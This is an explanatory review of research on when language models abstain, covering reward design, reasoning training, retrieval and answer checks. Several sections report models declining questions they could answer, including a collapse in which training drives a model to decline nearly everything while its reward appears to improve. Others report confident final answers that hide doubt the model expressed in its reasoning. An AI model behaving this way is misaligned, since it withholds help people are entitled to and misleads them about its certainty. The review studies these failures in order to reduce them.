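In principle, the reward for abstaining determines how confident a model must be before it answers. If a correct answer scores +1 and a wrong one −1, a reward of −0.5 for abstaining should make a model answer whenever it has more than a 25% chance of being right. A reward of 0 should raise this threshold to 50%, and a reward of +0.5 to 75%.

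Zhang and colleagues trained TruthRL with all three rewards, and in eight of nine settings its coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points. On TriviaQA, for example, Qwen3-8B answered 79%, 78% and 77% of the questions. The exception was Llama on PopQA, which answered more questions as the reward for abstaining rose (38%, 43% and 46%), when it should have answered fewer. In a separate series of runs, coverage was almost complete when the reward for abstaining was −1, the same as for a wrong answer. Coverage fell abruptly at −0.9 and changed little at higher rewards.

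The way GRPO normalizes scores may explain this. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If the attempts at a question include only abstentions and wrong answers, or only abstentions and correct answers, there are just two scores, and the division removes the size of the gap between them. An abstention reward of −0.9 then has the same effect as one of +0.5. The exact reward matters only when the attempts at one question include all three outcomes.

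Other experiments found much larger effects. In Wei and colleagues' own test on CRAG's factual questions, with retrieved documents, the same three rewards gave coverages of 85%, 76% and 66%. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B on MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions, with "I don't know" as a fifth option. One of the models went from never abstaining to always abstaining.

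| Reward for abstaining | Granite: correct | Granite: wrong | Granite: abstained | Qwen: correct | Qwen: wrong | Qwen: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 15.0% | 6.0% | 78% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41% |

The multiple-choice format may explain part of the difference. A model that guesses among four options is right about a quarter of the time, so its attempts at a question will often include all three outcomes. When they do, the size of the reward matters.

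Before training, and with no option to abstain, Qwen answered 67.5% of questions correctly and 32.5% incorrectly. Training with the highest reward for abstaining cut wrong answers by 22 percentage points and correct answers by nearly 20. This makes little difference overall to someone who would give up one correct answer to avoid one wrong answer, but it is a large improvement for someone who would give up three.

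Training with a reward of 0 was not clearly better than prompting alone, though. When Jha and colleagues offered the untrained model the fifth option, it got 65.4% of questions right and 27.3% wrong. After training, it got about as many wrong and ten percentage points fewer right. The test had only about 100 questions, so this gap could be due to chance, but a developer should always try the prompt before training.

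On open-ended mathematics problems, reinforcement learning alone did not teach Granite to abstain, because the model almost never wrote "I don't know" and so there was hardly anything to reward. Jha and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned it on a set in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the answers. After reinforcement learning, it got 35% right and 26% wrong, compared with 46% and 54% before training. When they instead used R-Tuning's method to choose which answers to replace, the results were worse, with 21% right and 34% wrong. They think this is because about 60% of the model's replies were already "I don't know" after fine-tuning.

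Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *UCPO* why a fixed reward for abstaining can make some models abstain too rarely and others too often. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention 0.8, and a model attempts a question eight times. If it answers correctly seven times and abstains once, the average is 0.975, so the abstention scores below average and training discourages it. If it answers wrongly seven times and abstains once, the average is 0.1, so the abstention scores far above average and training strongly encourages it. A strong model therefore stops abstaining, while a weak one may stop answering. With fixed rewards on mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B's abstention rate stayed near 0%, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose to 100% when the reward for abstaining was 0.5 or more.

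UCPO compares correct and wrong attempts only with each other and calculates the incentive for abstaining separately. This incentive is the credit that a correct attempt receives, multiplied by a factor that depends on the mix of attempts. With two correct answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions, the factor is 0.42, which encourages abstaining. With four correct answers, one wrong one and three abstentions, the factor is −0.14, which discourages it.

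In Zeng and colleagues' mathematics tests, UCPO raised the share of correct answers among those Llama gave from 19% to 28%, and among those Qwen3-8B gave from 75% to 80%. It did much worse on Zhang and colleagues' factual questions. Qwen3-8B answered 41% of the PopQA questions and got 72% of those answers wrong, and it answered only 17% of Natural Questions and got 35% of those wrong.

### Collapse into abstention

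Zhang and colleagues attribute the narrow range of answer rates partly to a mechanism described by Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. But Che and colleagues predict a more extreme result, in which a model under certain conditions drifts toward declining every question, including those it could answer.

Suppose a model answers a question with probability a. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's tendency to answer in proportion to a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when a is 0.5 but about 0.001 when a is 0.001. A model that almost never answers gets almost no evidence that its answers would have been right. Developers usually add an anchor, a penalty for moving away from the model's original behaviour. Che and colleagues prove that the standard anchor's pull is also multiplied by a(1 − a), so it too becomes weak when the model almost never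 answers.

In their analysis, the collapse requires three conditions. Answering every question must lose points on average. The decision to answer must depend on something that all questions share, so that the pressure to decline hard questions also affects easy ones. And the model must be able to choose to abstain during training.

Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of easy and hard questions. They tracked 500 new questions of the kind the model was good at. Within ten training steps, the median probability that it would answer one of them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less, in all three runs. When they forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000.

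A single run with a 7B model also collapsed within ten steps. It stayed that way for about 6,000 steps and then recovered.

When a model that has been losing points by answering stops answering, its average reward rises to zero, which can look like progress in the training log. Developers can catch this problem by regularly testing the model on questions it used to answer correctly.

Che and colleagues also found that GRPO can cancel the effect of the penalty for wrong answers. When a model rarely answers, each group of sampled responses contains at most one answer, and dividing by the group's standard deviation gives that answer the same weight regardless of the size of the penalty. A penalty of 4.5 should make the model answer only when its chance of being right is above 82%, but training instead encourages it to answer whenever that chance is above 50%.

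TruthRL did not collapse, but Che and colleagues see no contradiction. It uses a penalty of 1, which this effect leaves unchanged, and they suggest that its training questions may not have met the first condition. That explanation doesn't fit all of Wei and colleagues' results. On CRAG without documents, Llama got 40.1% right and 44.5% wrong before training, so its answers lost points on average. After TruthRL, it still answered 55% of the questions. The shared dependence between questions may have been weaker there than in Che and colleagues' experiments, which used a single designated word to decide whether the model would answer and did not test models that decline in free-form text.

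Their remedy resembles TAPS. During training, the model answers every question and learns to report its confidence. The system applies a threshold to that confidence only after deployment.

### When accuracy training removes abstention

Many developers train models to reason by rewarding correct answers to mathematics and programming problems, but don't train them to abstain. The reasoning training can remove a model's existing tendency to abstain.

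*AbstentionBench* tested 20 models on 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have a false premise or no known answer, and others leave out something essential. For example, a user gives a dog's prescription in milligrams per kilogram and asks how much to give her, but doesn't state her weight. To isolate the effect of reasoning training, *AbstentionBench* compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B respectively. The reasoning models' abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions they declined to answer, was 24% lower on average. It was lower even on mathematics and science questions, where reasoning training is meant to help.

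A second comparison used Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a version after each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved during the early stages, when the model learned from example replies and human preferences. It got worse in the last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check.

Raising s1.1's reasoning budget from 512 to 4,096 tokens made it more accurate, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The model often expressed doubt in its written reasoning and then gave a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models can recognise internally that a problem has no solution and still not abstain. This suggests that training models to reason mainly weakens their tendency to decline to answer, which should be easier to restore than the ability to recognise an unanswerable question.

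Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how much reinforcement finetuning reduces abstention and tried to restore it. They trained four small models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Before this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems. Afterward, it abstained on 8%, and the other three models abstained on 1% or less.

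For the repair, Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded the model for replying "I don't know" to those. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote these versions, for example by deleting a necessary fact. In a manually checked sample, 87% of o3-mini's changes were correct.

| Model | Abstention on unanswerable problems, before and after the repair | Accuracy on GSM8K | Accuracy on AMC 2023 |
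|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |

Shi and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as minimal, which is fair for most of their tests, but three of the four models lost 7 to 10 points on the AMC competition problems. That test has only 40 problems, so the size of the loss is uncertain. The smallest model needed a training mixture with 30% unanswerable problems before it learned to abstain. With 50%, Llama's average accuracy on the answerable tests fell from 36% to 25%.

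The repair also carried over to factual questions, raising Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention on unanswerable ones, such as where all aliens are located, from 9% to 99%. But all five of Shi and colleagues' answerable tests are mathematics tests, so the result doesn't show whether the model also began to decline factual questions that it could answer. A test of abstention in a new subject needs answerable questions too, because a model may also decline those, as the R-Tuning model did on 91% of GSM8K.

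### Do newer models still lose abstention?

The models in these two studies date from 2025 or earlier. Reasoning training does not always remove abstention: gpt-5-thinking-mini, a reasoning model, abstained on 52% of SimpleQA. But longer reasoning has also reduced abstention in at least one newer model family. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested models on 6,069 pairs, each with an image and an instruction for a robot, and found that GPT 5.4 abstained less at higher reasoning levels. Robot instructions are a narrow test, and the comparison varies how long one model reasons, not how its developer trained it.

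*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight recent models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. When the correct answer was among the options, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol abstained on 0.2% of questions. The Gemini models abstained on about 6%, the Claude models on 36% to 48%, and ChatGPT Astra on 63%. Recent models therefore no longer share a single tendency toward answering or abstaining, even within the same company.

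The test then replaced the correct answer with another wrong one, so abstaining was the only right response. Abstention rose by 5 percentage points on average, and the rise was statistically significant for only two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra. Astra's abstention rate rose from 63% to 74%, so most of its abstentions had little to do with whether a correct option was available.

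## Grounding answers in retrieved documents

Abstention training doesn't give a model any facts it lacks. Retrieval can, because a system fetches documents and places them in the prompt so that the model can answer from them instead of from memory. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, tested a small system that works in four steps:

1. An embedding model turns every passage in a collection into a vector, here a list of 384 numbers. Passages about similar things get similar vectors.
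2. When a question arrives, the same model turns it into a vector too.
3. The system compares the question's vector e_q with each passage's vector e_d by their cosine similarity, (e_q · e_d) / (‖e_q‖ ‖e_d‖), which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. It keeps the three passages with the highest scores.
4. It puts those passages and the question into a prompt, which tells the language model to answer only from the passages and otherwise to reply "Not enough information".

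The similarity score measures whether a passage is on the right topic, so a passage can score highly even if it lacks the answer or contains a wrong one.

Retrieval mainly removes errors about facts that the model never learned or that have changed since its training. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) asked 27 models 700 questions about the video game Minecraft. Average accuracy was 24.3% without documents and 68.5% with five passages from the game's wiki. The search found the passage each question was based on 91% of the time, so the models must have had the answer in the prompt for most of the questions they still failed.

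### When the documents lack the answer

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls documents sufficient if they support a plausible answer to the question. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) illustrates this with a question that asks which laboratory's room 404 gave the 404 "Page Not Found" error its name. A passage explaining that the error means the server can't find a page is on topic but insufficient, while one naming CERN is sufficient. A passage naming the wrong laboratory would also be sufficient, because the definition doesn't require the answer to be true.

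Joren and colleagues labelled 115 difficult questions by hand and found that the documents were insufficient to answer 45% of them. The table shows how five models responded to those questions. The last column, the share of answers given that were wrong, is calculated from the other columns.

| Model | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% | 81% |
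| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% | 40% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% | 79% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% | 71% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% | 78% |

All five models abstained at least half the time, but four of them were usually wrong when they answered. These figures rest on only about 52 questions. On three larger question sets, models given insufficient documents tended to answer wrongly more often than they abstained, especially when a question required combining several facts. The prompt for those tests probably contributed, since it required responses to end with "The answer is:" and did not include an option to abstain.

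Joren and colleagues also found that models abstained less once they had documents. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 84.1% to 52%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. Much of this fall is intended, since retrieval is meant to let models answer questions they otherwise couldn't. The figures appear to come from FreshQA, a set of questions about changing facts, where the documents contained enough information to answer 77% of the questions.

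The increase in wrong answers is more worrying. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no documents and 66.1% when the documents it was given lacked enough information. The second figure covers only those questions where retrieval fell short, and they may be harder than the rest.

*DeclineCraft* found the opposite effect on abstention. Its 300 unanswerable questions concern items that the wiki documented only after the models were trained and the documents were collected. One question is how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The collection covers only leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour, so the correct reply is "I don't know". With one search, the average share of such replies rose from 17.1% to 56.4%. The share that wrongly said the item didn't exist fell from 32.4% to 13.8%, and the share that attempted an answer fell from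 about 50% to about 30%.

The disagreement may come from differences in how often the models abstained without documents. Gemini and Claude already abstained on nearly every question, so retrieval could hardly make them abstain more. Most of the models in *DeclineCraft* rarely abstained without documents, and retrieving a page that listed every kind of armour except the one in question could lead them to abstain.

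### Checking whether the documents are sufficient

One remedy is to have a second model judge whether the documents are sufficient and withhold the answer if they aren't. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged this correctly for 93% of the 115 hand-labelled questions. But always withholding the answer in such cases would discard many correct ones, because the best models in Joren and colleagues' larger tests were right 35% to 62% of the time with insufficient documents. Some of these correct answers came from facts the model had learned in training, and others were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions.

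Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency judgment with the model's own confidence and set a threshold on the result. For Gemini, GPT and Gemma, this raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2% to 10%, compared with using confidence alone. However, the sufficiency judgment didn't help Gemma on Musique, a set of multi-step questions.

Training models to abstain worked less well. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on examples where they had replaced a fifth of the answers with "I don't know", all in cases where the documents were insufficient. On Musique, its abstention rate fell from 11.8% to 2.2%, and its rate of wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. Thakur and colleagues tested Trust-Align 3B, a model that did learn to abstain. It abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was built from, but it gave an answer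 to only 43.6% of the answerable ones.

A system can also search again if its first search misses something, as Rashtchian and Juan (2026) describe in *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG*. If a doctor asks about a patient's medications, diet and allergies, and the first search finds nothing about allergies, this Google product identifies the gap and searches for "rashes". Google reports that it answered 90.1% of 824 multi-step questions correctly.

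Each of those questions had a known answer, whereas *DeclineCraft* also tests unanswerable ones. When models could request up to two more searches, they admitted ignorance on 46.4% of the unanswerable questions, down from 56.4%, while their accuracy on answerable ones barely changed (68.5% to 69.3%). GPT-OSS 120B, for example, at first declined a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, but after searching further it found a passage about Magma Cubes and answered from that. More searching therefore suits a collection that probably contains the answer, but does harm when the answer is probably missing.

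Removing doubtful passages before the model sees them has a similar drawback. *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (Geissler, Carella and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter that kept only passages whose retrieval score passed a threshold. On HotpotQA, where the search worked well, the share of Llama-3 8B's answers that a judge model accepted rose from 74.5% to 78.8%. On TAT-QA, a set of financial questions where the search often missed the right passage, the share fell from 65.3% to 49.7%. A developer should measure how well the search works before adding such a filter.

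Retrieved documents may also answer only part of a question. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) tests such cases, in which a model should answer some parts and abstain on others.

### When the documents are wrong

A sufficiency check can't catch a document that clearly states something false. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, measured how much this matters with a benchmark called GRAB-RAG. It uses 1,000 questions from two standard sets, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and gives the model five passages in each of four conditions:

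- Supportive: all five slots contain passages that support the correct answer.
- Degraded: three slots do, and the other two hold passages that are on topic but lack the answer.
- Missing: all five passages are on topic but lack the answer.
- Misleading: one passage supports a wrong answer, and the other four lack any answer.

Setiawan made misleading passages by replacing the answer in genuine ones. In the passage for the question "Who sang 'I'm gonna run away from you?'", Tami Lynn became Anne Archer and the rest stayed the same. The substitution worked for 532 of the questions. The model should answer in the supportive and degraded conditions and abstain in the other two.

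Setiawan tested Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B under five policies. Three of the policies were prompts. One didn't mention abstention, one told the model to abstain if the documents were insufficient, and one also told it to reason first about whether they were sufficient. The other two policies compared the result with the model's memory.

With the plain instruction to abstain, the models almost never answered when the evidence was missing. They did so at most 3% of the time according to Setiawan's introduction, and at most 1% according to the detailed results. When the evidence was misleading, they answered 41.6% of the questions. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted error and only 3% were correct.

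The models had arguably followed their instructions, since the misleading passage contained enough information to answer and nothing else in the prompt contradicted it. An answer that repeats the passage is faithful to the source but false. A model that never learned who sang the song cannot detect the error by reasoning, and asking the models to reason reduced the rate only to 37.8%.

In a conflict check, the model answers once with the documents and once without them, from memory. The system abstains if the two answers differ and the model is at least 50% confident in the answer from memory. The other two-step policy, a passage check, uses a separate model to test whether any passage contradicts the answer from memory.

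| Policy | Answered when documents were misleading | Correct answers withheld, supportive documents | Correct answers withheld, degraded documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstention | 58.2% | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Told to abstain | 41.6% | 0% | 8.7% |
| Told to reason, then abstain | 37.8% | 5.3% | 11.5% |
| Conflict check | 13.3% | 49.8% | 55.7% |
| Passage check | 14.0% | 31.0% | 51.4% |

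The two right-hand columns cover only questions that a model answered correctly when it had supportive documents and was told to abstain if necessary, so the second row has a zero by definition.

The conflict check removed about two-thirds of the answers based on misleading documents, but it also withheld half of the correct answers based on good ones. A likely reason is that the models answered only 12% of the 532 questions correctly without documents, so when their memory disagreed with a document, the document was often right. Retrieval is most useful on questions where the model's memory is wrong and the document is right. The check also compares wording, so it can mistake two phrasings of the same answer for a conflict.

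Whether the check is worth using depends on how common misleading documents are. Suppose 10 of every 100 questions come with misleading documents, and the other 90 come with good ones from which the model would answer correctly. By Setiawan's figures, the check would prevent about 3 answers based on misleading documents and withhold about 45 correct ones. It would then be worth using only if a wrong answer does at least about 16 times as much harm as a correct one does good. If half the questions came with misleading documents, that figure would be a little under 2. The estimate somewhat understates the check's value because it leaves out errors the check prevents when the documents are good.

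Fasolino varied the number of false passages instead. The system, built on Llama 3.1 8B, retrieved three passages per question, and a program then altered names or numbers in them or inserted a "not". The model lost 35.7% of the answers it had previously got right when one passage was altered, 54.0% with two and 72.0% with three. Many of these losses were abstentions, which rose to 62.9% of replies when all three passages were altered. But some abstentions still repeated the falsehood. Of the replies that repeated an altered detail, 57.6% also declined to commit to an answer. A developer who counts every "not enough information" reply as safe would miss these.

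### When the model withholds what it knows

Instructing a model to answer only from the retrieved documents helps keep it from inventing facts, but it may then leave out facts it learned in training. Fasolino measured this with questions about well-known subjects, using 147 runs in each of three conditions.

| What the model received | Correct | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Passages retrieved normally | 77.6% | 12.2% |
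| No passages | 83.7% | 0% |
| Three true but irrelevant passages | 0% | 100% |

When given irrelevant passages, the model abstained every time, although it could answer most of the questions from memory. It also scored about six points higher with no documents than with normally retrieved ones. For example, it correctly named the San Francisco 49ers as the team Kaepernick played for when it had no documents, but replied "Not enough information" when given retrieved ones, because the search had missed the relevant passage.

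Fasolino cautions that the instructions differed between these conditions. "Answer only from the context" makes no sense without a context, so the model in the no-passage condition was free to use its own knowledge. The six-point gap therefore combines the effects of the documents and the instruction. It is also small, at nine runs out of 147, and the runs used only 37 distinct questions. The universal abstention is much too large to be chance, but no condition combined irrelevant passages with permission to answer from memory, so the test can't show whether the passages alone would have made the model abstain.

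*MuninAI* (2026) found a similar pattern in newer open models. Adding a fixed set of five retrieved abstracts to the prompt raised Qwen3.6's abstention rate from 22.6% to 74.9% and Qwen3.8's from 4.0% to 49.8%. Both models and gpt-oss-20b scored lower overall than they did without documents. When the search missed the relevant paper, the Qwen models responded as if they couldn't answer without it.

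Some of this over-abstention is inconsistent even within a single model. In *CalibraRL*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took questions on which an 8B model had abstained with documents in the prompt, and repeatedly sampled its answers to them. On some of those questions, nearly all the answers it gave were correct.

Whether a model should abstain when the retrieved documents don't contain the answer depends on the purpose of the system. An assistant that answers questions about a company's contracts should abstain, because a plausible answer from memory would be unsupported. For general knowledge questions, abstaining withholds correct answers that the model could have given from memory. A developer can let the model use its memory when the documents are insufficient and ask it to label the source of each statement, but this brings back some of the errors that the restriction to documents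 prevented.

### Evidence from larger models

Setiawan and Fasolino both tested compressed models with at most 8 billion parameters. Such tests can reveal a type of failure, but not how often it occurs in frontier models. A larger model stores more facts, so its memory should be a better check on a false document. A conflict check might then withhold fewer correct answers, though Setiawan didn't test this.

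However, larger models aren't reliably better at abstaining. Among the 20 open models in *DeclineCraft*, larger ones answered more accurately but were no better at abstaining when they lacked the answer. Newer models were no better at this either, across all 27 tested. The closed models in that test were small versions such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) found some benefit from size on answerable questions. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking abstained on 12% of the questions it had enough information to answer, while smaller models such as Llama-3.1-8B tended to abstain on more of them.

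In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested more than 30 models, including the leading ones of 2024 and 2025. They started with questions that the strongest models could answer from the supplied text, then edited the question or the text to introduce a flaw, such as a missing fact, a contradiction or a false premise. Some edits were mild enough that the model should still answer. After the others, the model should abstain (they call this "refusal") and give the right reason.

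Claude 4 Sonnet did best with single documents, abstaining for the right reason in 73.0% of the cases where it should have abstained. With several documents, its score was only 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 47.4%. These scores understate how often the models abstained, because abstaining for the wrong reason counts as a failure. Giving Claude up to 4,096 tokens for reasoning improved its score by less than one percentage point.

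GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the single-document questions on which it should have abstained, but it declined more than 60% of the answerable ones. Models that made fewer errors of one kind usually made more of the other (a correlation of −0.78).

*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent evidence on how models handle documents that contradict what they know. It tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on multiple-choice questions that every model could reliably answer without documents, and gave each model a text supporting a wrong option. On most of the question sets, the models chose the wrong option more than half the time. They did so least often on FaithEval, whose false documents contradict common knowledge more openly. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept to their own knowledge more often than the other three.

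These models had the right answer in memory, so missing knowledge can't explain their errors, though it can explain many of the errors in Setiawan's study. But Luo and colleagues didn't give the models the option to abstain, so their results can't be compared directly with the 41.6% in GRAB-RAG.

Only about a third of the explanations mentioned that the document conflicted with the model's prior knowledge. Those that did were much more likely to come with the correct answer. For Gemini and the two open models, the conflict was mentioned more often in the reasoning than in the explanation shown to the user. Many chat products hide that reasoning by default, so a user would see a confident wrong answer even when the reasoning mentioned the conflict.

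## Checking answers before they are shown

A system can also check an answer after the model writes it and before the user sees it. If the answer fails the check, the system can withhold it, delete the doubtful parts or look for more evidence. Most of these checks need no retraining, and some work on models that a company can only access through an API. However, they use more computing, make the user wait longer and remove some correct answers.

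### How the checks work

The simplest check is to ask the model the same question several times and measure how often its answers agree. A model tends to repeat a fact it has learned, but its guesses often vary, as DeepSeek-V3's did for Adam Kalai's birthday.

Comparing the exact wording understates agreement, because "Paris" and "It was Paris" are the same answer. Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping answers by meaning. *OpenHalDet* (2026) describes the steps:

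1. The model answers the question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. A small language model compares the answers in pairs and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. "Paris" implies "France", but "France" doesn't imply "Paris", so those two stay apart.
3. The system adds up the weights of the answers in each group, which gives the group a share p of the total.
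4. It calculates the entropy, −Σ p log p, over all the groups.

For ten answers with equal weight, the entropy is 0 if all ten mean the same thing, 0.61 if seven mean one thing and three mean another, and 2.30 if all ten differ in meaning. The system withholds the answer when the entropy is above a chosen threshold.

Other checks need only one answer. In self-evaluation, the model judges whether its own answer is right. A verifier is a second model that compares the answer with a source text, which may come from a search. The system usually splits a long answer into single claims and verifies each one. Probes, the small classifiers described earlier, read the model's internal activity. As *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* (2026) points out, the companies that sell access to proprietary models don't expose that activity, so their customers can't use probes.

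### Two answers and a judge

The clearest test of such a check on strong models is the one by Kalai and colleagues mentioned in the first section. A model answers each question twice. In a third call, the same model receives the question and both answers and checks whether the answers are consistent. If they are, the system shows the first answer. Otherwise it replies "I don't know".

They tried this in February 2026 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four leading models from the second half of 2025. For each model, they report its accuracy and its accuracy minus its share of wrong answers, which the table shows before and after adding the check. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives the share of wrong answers. For Gemini 3 Pro without the check, that is 71 − 43 = 28%.

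| Model | Correct | Wrong | Risk | Share of withheld answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 28% → 13% | 66% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 47% → 25% | 81% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 49% → 29% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 45% → 37% | 77% |

The last column is approximate because the published scores are rounded, but the check clearly did better than chance. Of the Gemini answers it withheld, 66% were wrong, compared with about 28% if it had withheld answers at random.

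In most of the remaining errors, the two answers agreed. About a third of the wrong answers from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok passed the check, compared with two-thirds of Claude's. Claude already declined to answer about a third of the questions without the check, so it may have been withholding the guesses that are easiest to detect.

For Gemini, the check avoided 19 wrong answers per 100 questions but lost 10 correct ones. Ignoring the cost of the extra calls, this is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least 0.53 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. For the other three models, the threshold is between 0.2 and 0.4. Few users would consider a wrong answer less harmful than that.

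### Stating the penalty in the prompt

The check lowers the accuracy of all four models by 3 to 13 points, so a developer who ranks systems by accuracy would still reject it. If the scoring subtracts 1 for each wrong answer, the check raises all four models' scores.

In that test, the prompt didn't mention a penalty, so the models couldn't adapt to one. Kalai and colleagues therefore ran the questions again with the scoring rule written into each prompt, which they call an open rubric. The prompt offered partial credit for abstaining, and a credit of 0.5 is equivalent to a penalty of 1 (by the formula t = L/(1 + L) given earlier). These are the scores per 100 questions at that penalty:

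| Model | Penalty not stated, no check | Penalty not stated, check | Penalty stated, no check | Penalty stated, check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43 | 52 | 46 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 28 | 18 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 2 | 21 | 22 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 14 | 14 | 17 |

Stating the penalty in the prompt helped every model. For Grok and Claude, it helped about as much as the check did, with one call instead of three. It therefore makes sense for developers to try this before paying for a check. Using both gave all four models their best scores.

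The models still answered too often when the penalty for a wrong answer was higher. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better to decline every question.

Kalai and colleagues also tested a stated penalty of zero, with a prompt to make a best guess. In this setting, the check raised accuracy by one or two points for every model. They conclude that open rubrics reward adopting the check at every penalty, including zero. But abstaining earns nothing at zero, so the third call picks the better of the two answers instead of deciding whether to abstain. The gain at zero therefore comes from having a second answer to choose from, and abstaining still reduces the number of correct answers.

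Stating the scoring rule in the prompt can also show whether a model's low accuracy comes from ignorance or caution. In a separate run on SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of questions right and o4-mini got 20.6%. With a prompt stating that wrong answers carried no penalty, o4-mini stayed at about 20%, but GPT-5-mini rose to 21.8% because it gave answers it had been withholding, and some of them were right.

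Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers when they ask a question. A product's developer can set one for them, but a single penalty won't suit every question.

### Errors that the model repeats

A check for agreement can't catch an error that the model makes every time. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* shows how this happens, using GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. It combines an instruction to abstain with a gate that uses three signals, each between 0 and 1:

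- A is the agreement among three answers to the same question.
- P is how similar the answer stays when the question is rephrased.
- C is the share of the answer's content words that appear in the supplied text.

The gate blocks an answer if 1 − (A + P + C)/3 is above 0.55. On ten questions whose two sources contradicted each other, it let GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini answer seven. The models had picked one source and kept to it, so A was at least 0.67, P at least 0.46 and C at least 0.26, which put the result at 0.54 or lower.

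The instruction made both models abstain on all ten, but it also made each decline one of ten answerable questions, which the gate did not do. The paper argues that the two mechanisms fail in different cases and work best together.

The results only weakly support this. With GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the combination scored the same as the instruction alone. With GPT-3.5-turbo, it did better on one question out of 50.

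The gate looked more useful on 100 questions without any supporting text, where it raised GPT-3.5-turbo's abstention from 62% to 100%. But C is always zero when there is no text, so the gate blocks any answer whose A and P add up to less than 1.35. It would probably block many correct answers too, but the test couldn't measure this because abstaining was the right reply to every question.

### Delay and cost

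In the check that Kalai and colleagues tested, the system can request both answers at the same time, but the judge can't start until both are finished. If each answer takes 10 seconds and the judgment takes 4, the user waits 14 seconds instead of 10. The delay is more noticeable than four extra seconds would otherwise be, because many chatbots display text as they generate it, while a checked answer can't appear until the check is finished.

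Generating the two answers in parallel doesn't reduce the cost. Kalai and colleagues spent US$2,778.56 on their experiment, mainly because the models reason at length before answering. If that sum covers three calls per question for each of four models and five versions of the prompt, each call cost about one cent, and the check would add about two cents per question.

Checking methods differ in how many times they run the model. According to *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026), scores based on word probabilities need one run, self-evaluation needs two, and semantic entropy needs one per sampled answer. *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* reports that published versions of semantic entropy require 5 to 20 times as much computation.

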